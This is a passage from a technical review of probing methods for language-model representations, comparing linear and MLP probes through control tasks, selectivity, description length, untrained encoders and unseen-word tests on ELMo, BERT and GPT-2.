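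| Dependency heads | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency heads | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency heads | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On tagging, both MLPs learn the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right. A few frequent words make up much of any text, so a probe can score well without memorizing the whole vocabulary. On dependencies, the MLP-1 predicts the arbitrary attachments slightly more accurately than the real ones, so its selectivity is negative.

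The text of Hewitt and Liang's paper reports selectivities of 16.7 for the bilinear dependency probe and 1.3 for the MLP-2 "with no regularization", but their table lists those values for probes with dropout. The error makes the bilinear probe's advantage over the MLP-1 look like 17.4 points instead of 7.3.

### Why selectivity does not split the gain

Researchers often take low selectivity as a sign that a probe is accurate because of memorization. Hewitt and Liang write only that greater expressivity "may" explain the MLP's small gain on tagging. Li and Subramani go further, treating lower selectivity in an MLP than in a linear probe as evidence that the MLP's extra capacity captures spurious correlations. Conversely, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity to show that the representation encodes the property.

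Neither inference is sound, because selectivity measures how much a probe could memorize, not how much it did. Two MLPs of the same design, both trained on the real tags, could beat the linear probe in different ways. One might memorize that "rental" is an adjective, while the other detects from context that the word modifies a noun. To compute their selectivity, a researcher trains a third MLP on random tags, and it scores 92.8%. If the first two are equally accurate, they get the same selectivity, because the control score comes from a different probe and doesn't show how either of them reached its answers.

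The selectivity gap on tagging is −21.5 points, which is the accuracy gap of 0.1 minus a control gap of 21.6. It would be the same whether the 0.1 points came from grammar or from memory. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues describe selectivity as an estimate of the capacity of a family of probes. Hewitt's blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, uses selectivity to compare two layers of ELMo and describes the results as consistent with the idea that probes exploit word identity, but not as confirmation of it.

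If a probe scored near chance on the control task, little of its accuracy on the linguistic task could come from memorized words. But even the most restricted linear probe in Hewitt and Liang's main results gets 64% of the random tags right, so none of their probes is near chance.

Li and Subramani's results on lexemes show that the usual reading of low selectivity can be misleading. Their probes predict a word's dictionary form, such as *walk* for "walked". The MLP is slightly more accurate than the linear probe at most depths but less selective, and both probes have selectivity close to zero. Li and Subramani conclude that surface correlations drive much of the accuracy, and that some of the MLP's extra signal reflects memorization. But a word's form almost always determines its lexeme, just as it determines its control label. In both tasks, the probe has to identify the word and return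 its label, so selectivity would be low even if the vectors represented lexemes perfectly.

The representation also affects control accuracy. Li and colleagues ran the tagging control task on GPT-2, where the MLP scored 69.6% and the logistic regression 48.8%. When they replaced GPT-2's trained weights with random ones, the scores fell to 45.7% and 35.8%, although the probes had the same capacity. The method that prompts GPT-2 without a separate probe scored highest on the trained model's control task, at 74.5%. Control accuracy therefore depends on how easily a particular probe can identify words from particular vectors.

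### Probes with less room to memorize

A better test restricts the MLP's capacity and checks whether its lead survives. If the lead came from memorized words, it should shrink as control accuracy falls. Hewitt and Liang chose one setting for each probe that combined high selectivity with high accuracy on the real task:

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
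| Part of speech | Linear | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP-1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech | MLP-2 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |
| Dependency heads | Bilinear | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| Dependency heads | MLP-1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Dependency heads | MLP-2 | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

On tagging, narrowing the MLP-1 lowers control accuracy by 12.2 points but accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Most of the wide MLP's capacity to memorize was evidently unnecessary for tagging. It is impossible to tell whether its 0.1-point lead at default settings came from memorization, because narrowing it removes exactly that much accuracy and a difference that small could be noise.

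Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the tagging experiment with MLPs of several widths. They used the same layer of ELMo but scored the probes on the test set, where Hewitt and Liang used the development set. Their results for the MLP-1 show the same pattern:

| Hidden units | Real tags | Control tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 |
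| 500 | 97.5 | 91.6 |
| 250 | 97.5 | 89.9 |
| 100 | 97.6 | 86.4 |
| 50 | 97.6 | 82.0 |

Control accuracy drops by almost 11 points, while accuracy on the real tags barely moves.

These figures also suggest that the tuned tagging MLPs had 45 hidden units, though Hewitt and Liang give the width as both 10 and 45. In Voita and Titov's results, halving the width from 100 to 50 lowers control accuracy by 4.4 points. Hewitt and Liang's 80.6% fits a width of 45 well, whereas 10 units would probably have scored much lower. An MLP-1 with 45 hidden units has about 48,000 parameters, almost the same as the full linear probe. Both reach 97.2% accuracy on real tags, so the hidden layer doesn't measurably improve accuracy at equal size.

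Tuning changes the comparison much more on dependencies. The MLP-1 led the bilinear probe by 3.3 points with default settings but trails it by 0.5 after tuning. Slightly more than half of this swing comes from the bilinear probe, which gained 2.0 points from a small penalty on large weights. Its control accuracy also rose, from 82.4% to 83.1%, so it did not improve by memorizing less. More likely, the default bilinear probe was overfitting, which accounted for part of the MLP-1's original lead.

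The rest of the swing comes from the MLP-1, which lost 1.8 points on real heads as its control accuracy fell by 8.7. It may have relied on memorized words for those 1.8 points. But the penalty on large weights restricts everything the probe computes, including useful combinations of features, so the loss doesn't measure memorization alone. The tuned bilinear probe and MLP-1 have similar control accuracies, 83.1% and 84.3%. Comparing them is the closest available test at equal capacity to memorize, and the MLP-1 has no advantage there.

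The MLP-2 still leads the tuned bilinear probe by 1.8 points and makes 20% fewer errors, compared with 4.9 points and 45% with default settings. According to the table's caption, this MLP-2 has hidden layers of 50 units. That amounts to about 105,000 parameters, a tenth of the bilinear probe's million, so size does not explain its lead. The paper's text, however, lists a penalty on large weights as the tuned setting for both dependency MLPs. The MLP-2 also scores 6.7 points higher than the bilinear probe on the control task, so it may still be memorizing to some extent.

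Hewitt and Liang tuned these probes for selectivity as well as accuracy, so the comparison favors probes that memorize little. At each probe's most accurate reported setting, the MLP-1 leads the bilinear probe by 2.8 points and the MLP-2 leads it by 3.7. The smaller lead of 1.8 points is a cautious estimate of how much an MLP gains on dependencies when it has less capacity to memorize.

### Which regularizers work

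Hewitt and Liang varied several restrictions one at a time. Their effects differ between the two tasks:

| Restriction | Part of speech | Dependency heads |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer hidden units | MLPs become more selective at little cost | same |
| Fewer training sentences | more selective | accuracy on real heads drops substantially |
| Penalty on large weights | works at the right strength | works especially well at the right strength |
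| Dropout | no consistent benefit for MLPs | large benefit for the bilinear probe, little for MLPs |
| Early stopping | little effect | MLPs become more selective |

Narrow hidden layers probably work because real tags require fewer distinctions between words than random tags do. The rank-10 linear probe shows that ten weighted sums are nearly enough for the real tags. Random tags follow no pattern, so the probe must distinguish thousands of individual words, which is difficult with only a few dozen hidden units.

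The benefit of fewer training sentences is partly an artifact. Cutting the data from about 40,000 sentences to 400 leaves many more test words unseen in training, which lowers the highest accuracy a probe can reach on the control task. Selectivity then rises even if the probe is just as able to memorize the words it does see.

Dropout, the most common way to regularize a probe, failed to make probes selective, which surprised Hewitt and Liang. With a dropout rate of 0.4, control accuracy on tagging rises from 92.8% to 93.4% for the MLP-1 and from 93.2% to 94.1% for the MLP-2. They note that reducing the gap between training and test accuracy, the usual goal of regularization, is not enough to make a probe selective. This may be because memorization in the control task generalizes to the test set, since a probe that has memorized the random tag of "run" gets it right in every new sentence.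 Dropout makes a probe less dependent on quirks of individual training examples, which can help on random tags as much as on real ones.

Dropout also leaves a wide MLP with plenty of capacity. At a rate of 0.4, about 600 of 1,000 hidden units remain active at a time, and Voita and Titov's MLP-1 predicts 91.6% of the random tags correctly with 500. Even at 0.8, the highest rate Hewitt and Liang tried, about 200 units remain active.

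Linear and bilinear probes have no hidden units to spread memorized information across. Dropout lowers the linear probe's control accuracy from 71.2% to 67.3%. It lowers the bilinear probe's from 82.4% to 73.7% while raising its accuracy on real heads, which is good evidence that the bilinear probe finds heads without relying much on memorized words.

### Objections to control tasks

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks do not resemble language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag. They also ask why researchers should penalize memorization, since learning a language involves memorizing many words.

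The first objection is fair, and it explains why selectivity can be negative. The probe has to resolve ambiguity to predict real tags, but it only has to recognize the word to predict random ones. The objection about memorization is weaker. People do memorize words, but if the probe learned from human annotation that "rental" is an adjective, its answer is no evidence that the language model had learned this.

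Pimentel and colleagues also dispute the conclusion Hewitt and Liang draw from the MLP's tendency to tag names like "Systems" as plural. They argue that because the MLP is more accurate overall, a researcher who relies on the linear probe will misjudge the representation more often. That may hold on average, but the linear probe was more accurate on singular proper names. More broadly, Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it.

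Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction. They start from the probe's cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. If T is the label and R the representation, this loss breaks down as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the vector, and I(T; R) is how much the vector could reduce that uncertainty. KL measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. A low loss can therefore mean that the vector is informative or that the probe has fitted the task well. Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate these two explanations.

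Zhu and Rudzicz then apply the same formula to the control task. With the subscript c for control, the difference between the two losses is

control loss − real loss = I(T; R) + KL_c − KL + constant

This difference is a version of selectivity that uses loss instead of accuracy. If the probe fits both tasks about equally well, the two KL terms cancel and the difference tracks the information in the vector. Zhu and Rudzicz recommend using such a control to choose probes, instead of relying only on performance on the real task.

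Their formula also shows why selectivity cannot explain the gap between two probes. If a linear probe and an MLP use the same vectors, I(T; R) and the constant are the same for both. Subtracting the linear probe's score from the MLP's leaves

(KL_linear − KL_MLP) − (KL_c,linear − KL_c,MLP)

The difference in selectivity between the MLP and the linear probe is the MLP's advantage in fitting the real labels minus its advantage in fitting the random ones. The information in the vector cancels out of this difference, and a probe can raise its selectivity just by fitting the random labels badly.

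The derivation wrongly treats the random labels as independent of the vectors. Each label is determined by the word, which can usually be identified from the vector. This does not affect comparisons between probes on the same vectors, where the term is constant. It would matter when comparing layers or models, because words are easier to identify from some vectors than from others.

Zhu and Rudzicz tested their account on part-of-speech tagging with multilingual BERT in English, French and Spanish, using more than 10,000 probe settings. They compared selectivity with a criterion from Pimentel and colleagues that randomizes the vectors instead of the labels. They report that the two "highly agree", although the rank correlations are only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. Zhu and Rudzicz consider this high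 because selectivity measured by accuracy and selectivity measured by loss correlate no better, at 0.06 to 0.13. But with correlations this low, the derivation, which covers the version that uses loss, may not apply well to the accuracy-based figures that most studies report.

Their experiments also qualify Hewitt and Liang's finding that linear probes are the most selective. On multilingual BERT, smaller probes were generally better by both criteria, but MLPs with one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than the simplest probes. Slightly penalizing large weights helped, while stopping training before 24,000 steps could make the probes worse.

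A more direct way to deal with word identity is to give it to the probe. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) trains one probe on a word's static vector alone and another on the static and contextual vectors together. The difference in performance shows what the contextual vector adds to what the word itself provides. The paper uses only linear probes, so its results do not explain the MLP's lead. Running the same comparison with an MLP would help explain that lead, because the linear probe and the MLP would then both have easy access to the word's identity. If the MLP led only because it identified words better, its lead should shrink.

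### Description length instead of accuracy

Voita and Titov keep the control task but replace accuracy with description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the vectors. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a good probe saves bits. The recipient also needs the probe, so the total includes the bits needed to communicate it. A long list of memorized words takes more bits to communicate than a rule that covers thousands of words.

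"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" estimates the total code length in two ways. The variational code includes the bits needed to send the probe's weights, and uses fewer bits for weights that can vary without affecting the predictions. The online code never sends the weights. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, both sides train the same probe on them, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They retrain after each block until the recipient has all the labels. The online code is shorter when the probe learns the task from fewer examples.

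The training data has about 950,000 words, and without any probe the labels would cost some 5.2 million bits. These are the description lengths for the MLP-1 on ELMo's first layer, in thousands of bits:

| Hidden units | Real tags, variational | Control tags, variational | Real tags, online | Control tags, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82 | 468 | 88 | 477 |
| 500 | 82 | 468 | 88 | 516 |
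| 250 | 82 | 473 | 87 | 574 |
| 100 | 82 | 525 | 87 | 683 |
| 50 | 82 | 648 | 90 | 790 |

With 1,000 units, accuracy on the real and control tags differs by only five points, but the control tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. Description length separates the tasks much more clearly because it includes the effort needed to reach a given accuracy.

Voita and Titov also report that description length depends less on the probe's settings. This holds for the real tags, whose description length with the variational code stays between 82,000 and 85,000 bits across all ten MLPs they tried, including those with two hidden layers. But the description length of the control tags rises by 38% as the MLP-1 narrows from 1,000 to 50 units, so a version of selectivity based on description length would still depend on the choice of probe.

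On ELMo's context-free bottom layer, accuracy was higher for the control tags than for the real ones in eight of the ten settings, while description length was always shorter for the real tags. A static vector identifies the word, which is enough to determine a random tag but not the real tag of an ambiguous word. Accuracy correctly reflects this difference, so Voita and Titov are too harsh in calling it wrong in those eight cases. Description length also shows that the random tags are harder to learn.

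Their most useful result on memorization comes from the variational code, which removes unneeded units during training. It reduced an MLP-2 with 1,000 units in each hidden layer to 55 and 35 units in its two layers for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the control tags. The pruned probe for real tags still reached 97.7% accuracy. Tagging at full accuracy therefore does not require the large memory that the control task does, although an ordinary MLP trained without this pruning might still memorize words.

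Voita and Titov did not include a linear probe, so their results cannot show whether a hidden layer shortens the total description length. The comparison would be informative because memorizing words adds bits to the description of the probe. If an MLP gained accuracy only by memorizing rare words, its total description length should be no shorter than the linear probe's. Memorization of frequent words would be harder to rule out, since a memorized tag that is used thousands of times can easily save more bits than it takes to store.

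## Memorization tested with untrained encoders, unseen words and dataset shortcuts

Control tasks measure how much a probe can memorize, but not how much it does memorize when the labels are real. Other experiments test this more directly by probing networks that never learned to use context, testing probes on new or invented words, or removing test items that a probe could answer by rote. Only some of these experiments compared linear and MLP probes. In one that did, nearly all of the MLP's lead on tagging disappears when the words are new. But removing the pairs that a probe could have memorized hardly reduces the MLP's lead on dependency labels and semantic roles.

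### Untrained encoders

A network with random weights has learned nothing about grammar, but it still mixes information from neighboring words into each word's vector. Hewitt and Liang built such an encoder by feeding ELMo's context-free word vectors into a BiLSTM with random weights, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, as ELMo does. The handling of context is random, but the word vectors come from the trained model, so they may already reflect that a word is usually a noun.

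| Task | Vectors | Linear or bilinear | MLP-1 | Gap in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Untrained BiLSTM | 96.3 | 97.1 | 0.8 | 22% |
| Part of speech | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 97.3 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Dependency heads | Untrained BiLSTM | 79.9 | 86.5 | 6.6 | 33% |
| Dependency heads | ELMo, first layer | 89.7 | 92.5 | 2.8 | 27% |

An MLP can therefore gain several points over a linear probe on vectors from a network that has learned no syntax from context, so a three-point gap on a trained model is not by itself evidence that training stored syntax in a nonlinear form. On dependencies, the two encoders differ less than the point gains suggest, because the linear probe made about twice as many errors on the untrained vectors and so left the MLP more to correct.

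It would be a mistake to subtract the untrained gap from the trained one to find the "real" gain, since that would give −3.8 points on dependencies. The difference between the gaps measures something else. If L is the accuracy of the linear or bilinear probe and M that of the MLP, then

(M_trained − L_trained) − (M_untrained − L_untrained) = (M_trained − M_untrained) − (L_trained − L_untrained)

On tagging, training the encoder raises the linear probe's accuracy by 0.9 points and the MLP's by only 0.2, so the gap narrows by 0.7 points. On dependencies, training raises the bilinear probe's score by 9.8 points and the MLP's by 6.0. The MLP can evidently learn from an untrained encoder some of what a simpler probe can extract only after the encoder is trained.

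The MLP may lead on the untrained vectors partly because it memorizes words. Hewitt and Liang's selectivities imply that the MLP-1 gets 95.5% of random tags right on these vectors, against 92.8% on ELMo's first layer. But the linear probe also memorizes more easily from them, at 75.7% against 71.2%. The bilinear probe for dependencies has handicaps with any vectors, such as lacking a term for how likely a word is to have dependents, so part of the 6.6-point gap may not come from memorization.

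Li and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on a GPT-2 with every weight reset to a random value, including the word vectors. The first column of scores is for a classifier that always gives the most common label:

| Task | Most common label | Logistic regression | MLP | Gap, random weights | Gap, trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.58 | 38.84 | 47.89 | 9.05 | 4.45 |
| Phrase type | 35.66 | 42.67 | 45.24 | 2.57 | 10.77 |
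| Entity type | 15.91 | 29.81 | 35.87 | 6.06 | 0.62 |
| Semantic role | 33.36 | 47.99 | 53.05 | 5.06 | 6.70 |
| Coreference | 78.33 | 78.33 | 78.33 | 0.00 | 5.84 |

On entities, the MLP's lead over the linear probe is ten times as large when the encoder has random weights as when it is trained. On semantic roles, the lead in points is similar for both encoders, but the MLP removes 10% of the linear probe's errors with random weights and 30% with trained ones. On phrase type and coreference, most or all of the gap appears only after the encoder is trained, so the MLP's ability to learn the task from scratch cannot explain it.

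The two probes read different layers, as they did with the trained GPT-2. This could matter more in a random network, where each additional layer probably makes the original word harder to recover.

### Less training data for the probe

An MLP probe can memorize only what is in its training data, so Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes on 100%, 10% and 1% of their labeled sentences in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They used MLPs with 1,000 hidden units and no linear probes, so their results are only indirect evidence about the gap between the two.

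Besides part of speech, they predicted supertags, which are detailed labels that specify what a word can combine with. Their data has 1,327 supertags and 45 parts of speech. The table compares the first recurrent layer of an untrained encoder with that of a language model trained on 63 million sentences. "Lookup" gives each word the label it has most often in the training data.

| Probe's training data | Part of speech: lookup | Untrained | Trained | Supertags: lookup | Untrained | Trained |
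|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

On part-of-speech tagging, the untrained encoder is only three points behind the trained one when the probe is trained on all the data, but 20 points behind, and worse than the lookup table, when the probe is trained on 1% of it. Zhang and Bowman suggest that a probe with plenty of data memorizes which tags go with which combinations of words. An untrained encoder supplies the combinations, but the probe can learn the tags for each one only from training examples that contain it.

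The encoder's word vectors are also random, which allows a direct test of memorization. An MLP probe trained on all the data reaches about 90.2% from these vectors alone, without context. Random vectors contain no information about grammar, so the MLP must have memorized the tags word by word. Its score nearly matches the lookup table's. The untrained recurrent layer adds 3.5 points by giving the probe information about neighboring words.

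Hewitt and Liang found the gap on their untrained encoder using probes trained on about 40,000 sentences, the setting where memorization helps most. If the gap does come from memorized combinations, it should shrink when both probes are trained on only a few hundred sentences.

### How much a vector reveals about neighboring words

The word-combination explanation requires that a probe can recover a word's neighbors from its vector. Zhang and Bowman tested this by training MLPs to identify a nearby word among about 1,000 moderately frequent candidates. The untrained encoder did better than every trained one. Trained encoders are still better for tagging, so their advantage there cannot come simply from preserving the neighbors' identities.

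Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, repeated the test on trained BERT and ELMo, with 8,282 possible words and an MLP with one hidden layer of 64 units. The "linear context" of their title means the words in order. They did not train linear probes. The scores are percentages of neighbors identified correctly, at the best layer for each position:

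| Word to predict | BERT | ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Previous word | 51.2 | 43.9 |
| Next word | 62.3 | 43.7 |
| Two words away | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| Three words away | 14.7 | 12.8 |

From BERT's context-free bottom layer, the same probe identifies only 6% to 12% of neighbors. Kunz and Kuhlmann propose the context-only hypothesis, that a probe learns its task solely from the identities of the neighboring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure in the vectors should be able to reject this hypothesis, but that the usual baselines do not let them. They think even a comparison with an untrained encoder cannot settle the question, because trained vectors might just contain a better compressed version of the context.

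The hypothesis is hard to reject partly because a powerful enough probe could in principle learn any of these tasks from the words alone. The practical question is how much of the task the probe still has to learn, and a linear probe can learn less than an MLP. A linear probe can add up what "rental" and "equipment" each suggest about a tag, while an MLP can also learn a tag for "rental" followed by "equipment" that differs from the one the sum would give.

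Control tasks do not measure this kind of memorization, because remembering combinations does not help a probe predict the control labels. Selectivity could therefore understate how much better an MLP memorizes than a linear probe does.

Like Zhang and Bowman, Kunz and Kuhlmann restricted their probes, but they got what looks like the opposite result. They used BERT's sixth layer or its bottom layer to predict dependency labels and whether two words are linked. The bottom layer, which contains no context, did better with up to 1,024 training examples for labels and 512 for links, but the sixth layer overtook it with more examples.

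The two results are compatible because the baselines differ. BERT's bottom layer comes from a trained model and identifies words clearly, whereas a random network does not. A probe on the bottom layer can therefore quickly learn that "the" is a determiner, and such easy cases determine the score when examples are few.

With small training sets, differences in accuracy may also reflect how fast a probe learns. ELMo's context-free vectors have 512 entries and its first layer has 1,024. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each context-free vector to a copy of itself, matching the first layer's size, the probe learned dependency labels faster and stayed ahead of the first layer up to about 2,000 examples. The copy adds no information, but it probably speeds up learning because each training step changes two sets of weights that do the same job. With all the data, the copy made almost no difference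 (72.9% against 72.7%), and the first layer reached 85.7%. Comparing a linear probe with an MLP on a few hundred examples would raise the same problem, since the two may learn at different speeds.

### Words that are new to the probe

*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) has the most direct test of memorized words, and it includes both kinds of probe. The vectors come from a transformer that translates Czech into English, and the task is part of speech. The procedure is simple:

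1. Split the training sentences at random into two halves.
2. Train the probe on one half only.
3. Score it on test sentences, separately for words that occur only in the half it trained on and words that occur only in the other half.

Since chance decides which half a word falls into, the familiar words are no more frequent or regular than the new ones. In an ordinary test set they would be, because new words are mostly rare. The MLP has one hidden layer of 512 units, and the scores are averages over ten random splits, with the largest training set of 30,000 sentences:

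| Vectors | Words | Linear | MLP | Gap in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With context | Familiar | 95.8 | 97.7 | 1.9 | 45% |
| With context | New | 95.9 | 96.1 | 0.2 | 5% |
| Static | Familiar | 93.5 | 98.4 | 4.9 | 75% |
| Static | New | 88.0 | 94.2 | 6.2 | 52% |

On the encoder's contextual vectors, the MLP loses almost all of its lead over the linear probe on unseen words. The remaining 0.2 points are smaller than the standard deviations across splits, which range from 0.4 to 0.7 points. The linear probe does equally well on seen and unseen words, so the MLP's tagging advantage on these vectors comes mostly from memorizing words.

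On the static vectors, the MLP leads by more on new words than on familiar ones. It cannot have memorized the new words, so the vectors must encode part of speech in a form that the linear probe cannot fully use. This agrees with the footnote by Qian, Qiu and Huang, whose test words were also new. Even within the same translation system, an MLP's lead can come from memorization on one set of vectors and from nonlinear information on another.

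The result for contextual vectors depends on the amount of training data. With 500 sentences, the MLP leads by 3.3 points on familiar words and 1.7 on new ones. With 10,000, its leads shrink to 2.3 and 0.7 points. The linear probe apparently needs more examples than the MLP to learn the same thing. It catches up on new words only with the largest training set.

The method also covers few common words. A word that occurs in n training sentences has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of appearing only in the half withheld from the probe. That chance is about 3% for a word in five sentences and about one in a million for a word in 20. Most running text consists of frequent words, so the 1.9 and 0.2 points do not translate directly into shares of an ordinary accuracy gap.

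### Sentences with nonsense words

The Czech words were new to the probe but not to the translation system. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) used words that were also new to the language model. They trained probes on ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank, then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences with invented words that had the right endings. The correct parse stays the same, so they reasoned that a probe that relies only on syntax should do as well as before.

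They tested the structural probe and what they call the perceptron probe, but not an MLP. Both probes predict distances in the tree, but the perceptron probe is trained to get the links right rather than the distances themselves. With the perceptron probe, the share of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still led a baseline of static vectors with word positions by 20.4 points.

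For the structural probe, Maudslay and Cotterell measured the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and gives every sentence of the same length the same typical tree. BERT's lead over this baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. Because the baseline's score cannot change, the correlation itself fell by the same amounts, 0.041 and 0.057. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by linking each word to the next.

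Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning as well as syntax. However, the experiment does not isolate memorization by the probe, because the words are also unfamiliar to the language model, which may compute worse vectors for them. Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge that either the probes or the models might be at fault, and that a fair test would also train the probes on invented words.

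The choice of vector may explain part of GPT-2's poor result. When a model split a word into fragments, the probe received the first fragment's vector, and invented words were probably split more often than real ones. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its vector for the first fragment cannot reflect an ending such as -s or -ed in a later fragment.

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, avoided invented words. They replaced content words with real ones that occur elsewhere in the same syntactic context, in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, and adjusted endings and articles to fit. The sentences are meaningless but mostly grammatical. They used a linear probe for directed, labeled trees, and again no MLP. The scores show how many points the probe loses on these sentences:

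| Language | Heads, multilingual BERT | Labels, multilingual BERT | Heads, mGPT | Labels, mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 7.3 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| English | 3.8 | 2.3 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| French | 4.4 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| German | 3.4 | 1.7 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| Russian | 3.2 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 3.0 |

Most of these drops are much smaller than 15.4 points. The comparison is rough because the probes and scoring differ, but it suggests that a good part of the earlier drop came from the strangeness of the invented words. Even the smaller drops may exaggerate the role of meaning, since annotators rated only 73% of the German, 78% of the English and 87% of the French sentences they checked as grammatical.

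In both experiments, a linear probe keeps much of its accuracy when word meanings no longer help. It is unknown whether an MLP would lose more accuracy. If the MLP's lead on dependencies came from memorizing which words go together, that lead should shrink on these sentences, because they don't contain the familiar pairs.

### Shortcuts in the test data

Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed test items that a probe could answer from memory, for example because the pair "pushed" and "Mary" had occurred in training. By their count, these were 97% of words in part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, 71% of names in OntoNotes, 62% of pairs in dependency labeling on the Penn Treebank and 32% of pairs in semantic role labeling. They scored linear and MLP probes on the full test sets and on the remaining items, for both trained BERT and BERT with random weights.

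The 97% for part of speech cannot be right if each of those words has only one label in the training data, as their definition requires. A lookup table would then tag about 97% of the words correctly, but Zhang and Bowman's got 89.9% on the same treebank. The figure makes more sense as the share of test words that occur in training at all, which would make the remaining words mostly new to the probe.

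In the table, the first number in each pair is for the full test set, worked out from the percentage drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report, and the second is for the items that remain:

| Task | BERT's weights | Linear | MLP | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | Trained | 96.8 → 83.3 | 97.1 → 84.3 | 0.3 → 1.0 |
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | Random | 66.0 → 24.8 | 82.9 → 48.8 | 16.8 → 24.1 |
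| Entity type, OntoNotes | Trained | 92.9 → 88.0 | 89.3 → 84.6 | −3.6 → −3.4 |
| Entity type, OntoNotes | Random | 50.7 → 35.8 | 59.7 → 38.5 | 9.0 → 2.7 |
| Dependency label, Penn Treebank | Trained | 86.6 → 78.6 | 93.1 → 86.9 | 6.6 → 8.3 |
| Dependency label, Penn Treebank | Random | 52.6 → 33.6 | 65.2 → 44.1 | 12.6 → 10.5 |
| Semantic role | Trained | 73.3 → 67.8 | 84.6 → 80.3 | 11.4 → 12.5 |
| Semantic role | Random | 51.0 → 44.5 | 59.8 → 51.1 | 8.9 → 6.6 |

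Ray Choudhury and Kalra were mainly interested in the encoders. Accuracy falls much further with random weights than with trained ones, and they conclude that probes depend on memorization far more on random encoders than on trained ones.

On dependency labels and semantic roles, removing the familiar pairs narrows the MLP's lead over the linear probe when BERT has random weights but widens it slightly when BERT is trained. The pattern is the same on the web treebank and with RoBERTa. If the lead on trained vectors came from memorized pairs, removing them should have shrunk it. The lead does shrink when measured as the share of the linear probe's errors that the MLP removes, from 49% to 39% on dependency labels and from 42% to 39% on roles, but most of it remains.

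This evidence covers only whole pairs. A probe may still memorize that "Mary" is usually an agent, regardless of the verb, even when familiar pairs are removed. But both kinds of probe can use that information, so it is a less obvious source of the MLP's lead than memorized pairs. The lead may also come from averaging the two words' vectors, which handicaps the linear probe on both familiar and unfamiliar pairs.

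The results for part of speech are less clear. With random weights, the MLP's lead on the Penn Treebank grows from 17 to 24 points on words that should be hard to memorize. BERT splits unfamiliar words into familiar fragments, so the MLP may have memorized fragments such as a final -s or -ing. But on OntoNotes, the lead shrinks from 18 to 11 points with random BERT and grows from 17 to 24 with random RoBERTa. Memorized fragments do not obviously explain that difference.

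On one task in this study, training the encoder helps the MLP more than the linear probe, unlike in the comparison with the untrained BiLSTM, where it helped the simpler probe more. The probe has to decide whether a dependency links two words. On the Penn Treebank, after familiar pairs are removed, the MLP scores 86.7% with trained BERT and 80.1% with random weights. The linear probe scores 64.5% with trained BERT and 63.1% with random weights, and with RoBERTa it does slightly better with random weights. A linear probe that receives only the average of two vectors can barely do this task, so its scores hardly reflect what training has added.

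## How the gaps change from layer to layer

Most of the gaps reported so far come from a single layer or a blend of several. Each layer mixes more context into a word's vector and usually makes the word itself harder to recover, and these changes may not affect a linear probe and an MLP equally. The gap on inflection stays small at nearly every depth, but the gap on dependencies almost doubles between ELMo's two recurrent layers. The gap on lexemes varies most. In English, the MLP usually leads by several points in the middle layers and often falls far behind in the last layer, partly because of how the researchers fitted the two probes.

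### ELMo's two layers

Hewitt and Liang trained the same probes with default settings on both layers. The last two columns follow from their accuracies:

| Task | Layer | Linear or bilinear | MLP-1 | Gap in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | First | 97.2 | 97.3 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Part of speech | Second | 96.6 | 97.0 | 0.4 | 12% |
| Dependency heads | First | 89.7 | 92.5 | 2.8 | 27% |
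| Dependency heads | Second | 84.5 | 89.5 | 5.0 | 32% |

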